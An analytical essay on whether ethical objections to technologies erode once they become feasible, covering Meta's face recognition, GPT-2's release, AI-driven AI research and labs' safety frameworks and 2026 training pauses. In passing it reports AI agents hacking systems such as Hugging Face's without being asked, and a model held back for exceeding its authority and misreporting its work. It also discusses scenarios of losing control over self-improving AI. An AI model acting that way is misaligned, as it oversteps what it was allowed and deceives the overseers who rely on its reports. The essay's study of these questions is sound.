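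In November 2021 Facebook, whose parent company had just renamed itself Meta, shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs and deleted the face templates of more than a billion people. The system suggested the names of friends, so shutting it down went further than declining to identify strangers. The company cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. In 2020 it had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company records someone's face. Its objection was therefore at least partly self-protective. Meta did not promise to stay away from the technology, and it told Vox that the decision did not cover its future products for virtual worlds.

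In 2024 Meta brought back face recognition to detect advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people regain access to their accounts. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature for its camera glasses, called Name Tag internally, that would tell wearers who they were looking at. It might recognise only people the wearer already knew on a Meta service, or it might also recognise strangers with public Instagram accounts. An internal memo from 2025 suggested launching in a "dynamic political environment" when campaign groups would be busy with other matters. Meta said at the time that it was still considering its options and that similar products were already on the market.

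If Meta releases the wider version, feasibility will be a poor explanation. The company could name faces in 2017 and held back for at least nine years. In that time it gained a successful product that the feature would make more useful. In 2024 two Harvard students showed how well face recognition suited Meta's glasses by connecting a pair to PimEyes and identifying strangers on the street. Competitors' tools also let Meta argue that the harm would happen anyway. The memo is the most revealing evidence, because people who had come to believe that the feature was harmless would have had less reason to hope that its critics were busy. The people who wrote it were thinking about opposition, and nothing in it suggests that they had changed their minds about whether the opposition was right.

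### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not publish the full version of its language model GPT-2. The model could continue a passage of text in convincing prose, which was new at the time. OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and automated abuse. It released a much smaller version and promised to discuss the policy again in six months.

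OpenAI's promise about GPT-2 concerned only the model's release, unlike the promises about weapons. OpenAI was happy to have built the model. Like the biologists before Asilomar, it became worried because the work had succeeded. It acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it was trying to gain time for a public discussion.

The company then released larger versions in stages. A language model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values set during training.

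| Month in 2019 | Largest version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that month two graduate students from Brown University published their own version of the full model. OpenAI gave other reasons for releasing its own full model in November. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and researchers at Cornell had found that people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version that was already public, so releasing the full model would add little to what a propagandist could already do.

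These reasons bear directly on the original worry, and OpenAI gave them at the time, so this was mostly a revision. The evidence was weaker than it sounds, though. Nine months is a short time to detect misuse, especially of smaller models, and OpenAI's partners had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But nobody had much to gain commercially from the release, since OpenAI gave the model away, and no customer or government was pressing for it.

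OpenAI's release of its next model, GPT-3, shows how a safety argument can survive when it suits the business. In 2020 the company offered GPT-3 only through a paid service and did not publish the model itself. It said this made misuse easier to stop and that the income would pay for its research. Both reasons were probably sincere, but because they supported the same decision, it is impossible to tell how long the concern about misuse would have lasted if it had cost the company money.

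### How often ethics is the reason

All of these cases became famous because somebody objected in public. Chappidi and Singh studied more generally why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. They first reviewed academic papers, journalism, and reports from industry and campaign groups, and sorted the reasons into six categories. They then looked for those reasons in the 91 public cases from the repository of AI incidents and the 17 cases from their survey of practitioners. A case could have several reasons. For some categories, the paper gives two slightly different counts of public cases, and the table includes both.

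| Category | Example | Public cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Protests by users or employees | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | Data protection law | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development challenges | Poor performance, missing data | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities | 3 or 10 | 9 |
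| Resource constraints | Cost, lack of expertise | 4 | 9 |

Even in the public cases, which come from a collection of scandals, ethical concerns were often not the only reason. About half involved pressure from outsiders or staff, so an organisation may have yielded to that pressure rather than to the ethical argument. In the survey, all three cases with an ethical concern had at least two other kinds of problem. Five respondents' organisations had continued with a system against their advice, and none of these respondents gave an ethical reason for stopping.

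"Ethical concern" is also a broader term than "moral objection". About half of the 81 public cases involved bias or discrimination. A company that withdraws a biased hiring tool may be willing to sell an accurate one, in which case its objection was technical. Moral objections must therefore account for only some of the 81 cases, and nobody has counted how many.

The survey had only 28 eligible respondents, whom Chappidi and Singh recruited largely through professional networks, so the proportions are rough. If they are close to right, organisations drop most abandoned AI projects for practical reasons. They often revive such projects. Several respondents expected to return to theirs with more time or staff, and in one publicly documented case, Malta halted a video surveillance programme and then appointed a new board to oversee it years later. Better and cheaper AI will remove many of the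 practical obstacles. When companies revive projects for that reason, outsiders may think the companies have abandoned their principles, even where nobody had objected on principle.

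## AI that does AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when no machine could do this. He expected that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one, and that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine would tell them how to keep it under control.

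AI companies now openly work towards AI that does AI research. People warned about it long before it was feasible, and some of them now lead or have led companies that pursue it. On the surface, it seems to fit the claim that ethical objections erode once a capability becomes feasible better than any other current case.

### Warnings before there was a path

The resemblance depends on whether the early warnings were moral objections. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gathered more than 100 researchers and other thinkers at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sets out the 23 principles they produced. Under the 22nd, AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The page reports 5,720 signatures. The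 signatories include Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

The signatories asked for control, not a ban, so any of them could later build a self-improving system without breaking their word, as long as they controlled it strictly.

Scientists from China and the West went further when they met in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed forbidding any AI that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), described this as a call to prohibit AI that can improve autonomously.

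The Beijing red line can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, it forbids a lab from building a system that could improve itself unaided, even if the lab never lets it do so. On the looser reading, a lab's AI may do any amount of the work as long as managers approve each training run and engineers take some part in it.

Most of the people who drew this line are not those now closest to crossing it. The list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. For the Beijing meeting, it includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The heads of those three labs signed a one-sentence statement in 2023, organised by the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside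 pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not mention self-improvement or commit them to anything. None of the three labs seems ever to have promised to forgo self-improvement.

Most of these warnings were also about danger. If someone objects to a self-improving system because they fear losing control of it, that objection would no longer apply to a system that reliably stayed under control. By the definitions used here, it is a technical objection with a moral motive, and better safety methods would answer it.

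A clearer moral objection came in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 106,000 people have signed. The requirement for public buy-in would still apply if everyone knew the technology was safe, because it concerns who is entitled to decide. But the signatories were objecting to where self-improvement may lead, and AI was already writing code inside the labs when they signed.

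The first premise of the erosion claim is therefore weak in this case. Before 2025, some people may have thought that building self-improving AI was wrong no matter how safe it was, but the best-known statements don't include that objection, and the labs' leaders didn't raise it.

### From a safety plan to a target date

In July 2023, OpenAI adopted a version of the goal before anyone knew how to reach it, announcing a plan to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and OpenAI argued that people would need AI's help to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Sutskever led the project with his colleague Jan Leike. If his signing the 2017 principles reflected any reluctance, the discovery of a workable method can't have overcome it, because none existed when he took up the goal.

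By October 2025 OpenAI's goal extended beyond safety research. Altman said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said it might fail completely, but the public ought to know about the goal because its possible effects were so large.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a programming system based on Gemini, had found improvements that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An AI system was helping to build its successor, though only slightly, and the company presented this as a gain in efficiency.

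In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the public a much more detailed account, including figures from inside the company.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
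| Speed-up Claude achieved on a standard optimisation exercise | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
| How often Claude's suggested next step beat the researcher's, where the researcher had gone off course | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |

A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It had good reason to, because METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, found in 2025 that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People are probably no better at judging their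 own speed now, even though the tools have improved enormously.

Anthropic said that AI could not yet design its own successor without people, and that it would not inevitably become able to. It described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction, or AI takes over the research entirely. It expected the second. It also wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company in that position can gain from describing its product as frighteningly powerful, though a call for an industry-wide pause seems unlikely to attract investors.

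### METR's assessment and the sceptics

That autumn, a small METR team spent 11 weeks checking some of this against Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

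The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check it properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. If that is true, the company was both keeping a dangerous method from spreading and protecting its lead.

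Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which seems to be why a factor of two matters. In August the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report, which METR was allowed to read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought exceeding two was "plausible". One of its indicators implied 1.97. After METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, concluded from her own reading of the report and Anthropic's rules that the threshold had "already been crossed".

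Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that critics doubted Anthropic's June warning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

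Sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that AI will soon do the whole job of research. Most of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, whereas researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking. In Anthropic's own data, Claude's suggestions for the next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time in 129 cases chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already good, suggestions from Claude models were better only about 20% of the time. Speeding up one stage of research can also cause delays at the next. Anthropic found that once AI was writing most of the code, the people reviewing it could not keep up.

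Anthropic replies that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from trial and error, which AI now does well. On that view, AI could greatly speed up research without ever having good judgement.

The disagreement makes it hard to say when the capability became feasible. A modest version existed by 2025, and the complete one did not exist in November 2026. But OpenAI probably would not have published a date for an automated researcher unless it saw a way to build one. A reasonable latest date for feasibility is October 2025 at OpenAI and the summer of 2026 at Anthropic.

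### People who left, and people who protested

The most informative objectors are those who worked in the labs. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic to keep working on alignment. He was complaining about OpenAI's priorities, and he had helped lead its plan to automate alignment research, so his resignation is not evidence that he objected to AI doing research as such.

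Daniel Kokotajlo's objection is a better example of one that lasted. He left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. The following year he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company automates its own research and may lose control of the resulting AI. He objected because of the danger, so he might change his mind if the danger went away, but he kept his objection as the capability came closer.

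When the people most opposed to a project resign, the lab's average opinion of it becomes more favourable even if nobody changes their mind. An outsider comparing surveys from before and after the resignations could wrongly conclude that staff had dropped their objections.

About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Katsuyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that AI researchers took part. Four days after the protest, a man calling himself Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on a hunger strike there. He demanded that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop developing AI altogether and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis's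 *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026).

Few have gone that far. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) finds a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their willingness to take drastic measures. The gap could mean that their objection is shallow, but it could equally mean that they think hunger strikes don't work. In any case, most of the protesters had no part in building the technology, and the erosion claim is about people who build it.

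### Why the labs carry on

Amodei gives the fullest defence of continuing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop AI first, that it will bring enormous benefits, especially in medicine, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

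He also thinks a careful company can improve other companies. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says rivals then become more interested in those practices. This works best for a company in the lead, and he admits that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

None of these reasons depends on a recent technical success. Amodei says the same reasoning led him to help found Anthropic, years before AI could do much research. An argument that appeared only once there was a path to the capability would suggest that ethical objections had eroded, but this one is older. It is a version of the replaceability argument and, like other versions, relies on the company's own opinion of who is careful.

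Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician, rejects the reasoning altogether in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He argues that people on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever their competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that other writers on AI safety have debated at length.

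Both sides could accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about whether one company stopping alone would reduce it. Anthropic argued in June that this would change which company leads but would not create the wider public discussion that is missing. Häggström's side can answer that a leading lab would provoke that discussion by giving up its position. No leading lab has tried this, so there is little evidence either way.

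### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a limit on its use of AI to improve AI, along with a delay to its next training run. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and "a first small step". He also proposed a law requiring every frontier company to wait longer.

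| | Anthropic's wait | Proposed legal wait |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Who has to wait | Anthropic | Every frontier AI company |
| Which models | Those that advance the frontier | Those with significantly greater capabilities |
| Who could lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified government agency |

The waiting periods are meant to limit the speed of self-improvement without forbidding it. They would stop a new model from going straight to work on the next one. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years for mundane jobs such as filtering data. At the other, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.

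Waiting to use a new model delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, then in a wait of *w* days the lab does work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 14-day wait therefore delays the lab by 2.8 days if the new model makes research 25% faster, seven days if it makes it twice as fast, and 12.6 days if it makes it ten times as fast. The wait delays progress only slightly when models improve gradually, and more when each model is a large improvement, which is when Amodei is most worried.

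These losses add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, and the 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. The estimate depends on a guess about how much each generation of AI will speed up the next. But Häggström reached a similar conclusion with simple arithmetic. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six generations of models would give people 84 days.

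Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The two waits are consistent, because a company loses more by waiting alone than by waiting when its rivals must wait too. They also give a rough idea of how much the company will give up for this objection without an agreement.

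The wait may prove more useful as a precedent than as a delay. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen it, and extending an existing procedure for holding a model back is easier than creating one. The 14-day limit on embryo research is a reason for caution, since scientists began to question it once it restricted their work.

### Objections that arrive late

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development. Amodei thought this "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about safety from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, which he thought companies must pursue "very carefully, if at all", and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

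His worry grew as the capability became feasible, as Hinton's had, and as the biologists' had in 1974. This is evidence against the broad idea that technical success stops people from asking moral questions. It is not a counterexample to the erosion claim, which concerns only objections that people held before a path to the capability appeared. Objections that started later have not yet been tested much.

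If Amodei had objected in 2017, fallen silent when the work went well and objected again in 2026, the answer would be different, because the first objection would not have survived the work's success. Its return would show only that the loss was not permanent. By then the company would have customers, shareholders and staff who depended on the work, so the renewed objection might come too late to stop it and have much the same practical effect as continued silence.

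A late objection may also be narrower than the early ones. The Beijing scientists wanted human approval and assistance whenever an AI system improved itself. Amodei objects most firmly to the extreme case, in which nobody intervenes or understands what is happening. Many arrangements fall between the two, with people approving work they only partly follow. A retreat by Anthropic from the broader objection to the narrower one would look like erosion, but there is no sign that this happened.

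Full recursive self-improvement, the extreme case, is a better test because it is still in the future. Amodei wrote that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" when AI could not yet do it. Historians rarely have such a clear, dated statement from the person who will make the decision. If Anthropic later goes ahead because researchers have found a way to keep such systems under control, it will have revised its view for a good reason. If it goes ahead because OpenAI or a Chinese lab did so first, rivalry will be the more likely cause. Erosion of the objection would be the best explanation only if the danger looked much the same, no rival had done so first, the company decided that the risk was acceptable after all, and historians could rule out concern for the share price.

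## Promises to stop when a danger threshold is reached

Amodei warns against full recursive self-improvement without saying what Anthropic would do to avoid it. Safety frameworks are meant to be firmer, because they set out in advance what would make a company stop. The company promises to have protections ready by the time its models become dangerous, and to halt if they aren't, but it does not promise to give up the capability altogether.

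Suppose Carla's company is still developing its tool for identifying strangers. It promises that once the tool names the right person in nine photographs out of ten, work will stop until anyone can remove their own face from the database. Nine out of ten is the capability threshold, and the company needs a test, such as a fixed set of photographs, to know when the tool has reached it. The removal system is the safeguard, and stopping work is the halt.

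A promise like this is easy to make because the company doesn't have to give up anything at the time. Later, the company can raise the threshold, find the test inconclusive, settle for a weaker safeguard or cancel the halt, and it may have a defensible reason each time.

### The first two years of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when AI models did little more than chat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a promise to the public not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

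The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In a post about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

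Anthropic's promise made a difference for the levels it had defined. The company built filters to block dangerous material about weapons and activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

Anthropic also loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently, so that reaching it would trigger more testing and preparation instead of the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval between rounds to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security standard did not have to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

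Anthropic gave specific reasons for these changes, such as that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. Those reasons may be sound, and some revisions made the policy stricter. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### The promise to define the next level

In the early policy, Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each blank level by the time it developed models at the level below. Without this promise, the company might have to decide what counted as too dangerous when it already had a dangerous model it wanted to sell.

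Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its public log of changes mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Critics complained that the company had still not defined ASL-4, as it had promised in 2023. Anthropic had not broken the policy in force that May, and in March it had added a higher threshold for weapons, which partly fulfilled the old promise. But the critics were right in substance, because Anthropic withdrew the promise just before it would have had to keep it, and in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely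 undefined.

### What version 3 changed

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold at which AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3 of the policy, which no longer contained that threshold.

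| | Before version 3 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not train or deploy the model | Report the risk and explain any decision to go ahead; delay only in certain cases that depend on rivals |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Company commitments, partly undefined | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Threshold for AI research | AI can replace an entry-level researcher; a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | AI can compress two years of progress into one |
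| Safety goals | No public roadmap | A public roadmap that the company calls non-binding |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

Version 3 still obliges Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could dramatically accelerate research, it must delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own are as good.

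Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clear, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks, but Anthropic thought the higher levels needed much more government help than that.

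The third reason was that the science was too uncertain. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

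The new research threshold also proved hard to define. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July, when it specified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall AI progress was no faster than before, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. That autumn the company said it had met the threshold anyway, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Under the old policy, reaching even the lower research threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Under version 3, reaching the new threshold commits the company to pursue the goals in its roadmap and, if it heavily redacts its risk report, to have an outsider review the report.

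### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics complain that Anthropic told the public it would stop if it could not make its models safe enough, then withdrew that promise as the more demanding levels came closer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the old policy as a commitment to pause if the models' capabilities exceeded Anthropic's ability to control them.

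Anthropic's promise had always been conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation, traces an escape clause through the earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it, so that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and the company did not correct them.

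Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. The company defends the change partly by arguing that the old rule discouraged candour. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could force an expensive halt. Outsiders cannot tell whether that incentive influenced the judgement about Opus 4.6, which is a good reason to remove the incentive or have someone else make the judgement.

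Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the new reports, and that Anthropic would mostly be evaluating itself. They thought that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

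Anthropic changed the rule openly, though the new version took effect the day it was announced. There is no sign that the company had trained a model that the old rule required it to stop, so in that sense it withdrew its promise rather than breaking it. But people value a promise to halt because they expect the company to keep it even when halting would hurt the company. If the company can cancel the promise by publishing a new version, the promise is little more than a statement of current intentions.

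### OpenAI's rival clause

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has explicitly allowed the company to adjust its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

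OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's second escape clause, which could apply before a rival had released anything. OpenAI's requirements stand until a rival's release gives it a reason to relax them, whereas under version 3 Anthropic starts with more modest commitments and adds to them if its rivals do well or fall behind.

Each clause relies on a version of the replaceability argument and makes one company's restraint depend on another's. If every company promises to adopt strict safeguards if all the others do, they could all keep that promise by being strict or by all being lax, since each would be waiting for the rest. One careless competitor frees all the others from their commitment. A clause like OpenAI's starts with strict safeguards in place, but a single reckless release can lead one company to loosen its safeguards, which gives the next a reason to do the same. OpenAI's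 requirement to stay more protective than the rival would slow this decline if the company applied it honestly.

### The halts of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, and it slowed the work.

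OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

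Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around the start of September, it disclosed that it too had paused training, for several weeks, after two incidents involving its models. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had meanwhile signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories.

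On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026).

Anthropic's training delay in November was unusual because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its next model from theft and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic announced the delay together with its 14-day wait before using new models in AI research.

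| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Some work on Astra, and so possibly its release | Released on 3 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until it had more evidence of alignment |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
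| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next models | At least six weeks, until January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

Delaying a release keeps a model from the public, but the company still has it and may use it. Jain said development had to be safe inside the company too, but that the bar for shipping a model to users was "extremely high", which suggests a lower one for internal use. Delaying training goes further by postponing the capability itself. Forgoing a capability would mean deciding not to build it, and neither company did that. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) reports that when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it said other new models would follow soon.

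The cancelled release is also weak evidence of moral restraint, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and finds it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to sell it.

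### Why the promise weakened and the halts came anyway

The erosion claim does not explain version 3 well. The old policy's objection to training dangerous models without adequate protection had a moral motive, but it was a technical objection, because better protection would have answered it. Anthropic still believed that very capable models need strong safeguards, since version 3 recommends them to the whole industry, but it stopped promising to provide them regardless of what its rivals did. The best candidate for erosion is the series of changes to the thresholds, because the company's opinion of what counts as dangerous shifted as its models improved. However, those shifts may equally reflect what it had learned from testing.

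Anthropic itself cites competition, but it already had formidable rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It had also hoped that governments and other companies would be bound by similar rules by the time the hard levels arrived. When that looked unlikely, Anthropic could expect to lose more by keeping the promise.

Nobody knew at the start what keeping the promise would require, because Anthropic had promised to meet standards it had not yet written. ASL-3 turned out to be feasible, and the company met it. The higher levels might have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the security needed to protect models from theft by the most capable states "currently not possible". Scientists similarly accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research before it restricted anything they could do.

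The commitments Anthropic kept support this explanation. If it had simply become less concerned about danger, it would have had little reason to keep the ASL-3 safeguards or to promise delays when it is ahead or its rivals are careful. It kept commitments when it could withstand the harm to its business and dropped them when that harm was unknown or ruinous. Competition matters mainly because it determines much of that harm.

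Anthropic's halts came after it had removed the binding language. By July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment required it. So a company can halt without having promised to. Anthropic's pause on general releases even resembles the old rule, since it is withholding models until an inadequate safeguard is improved.

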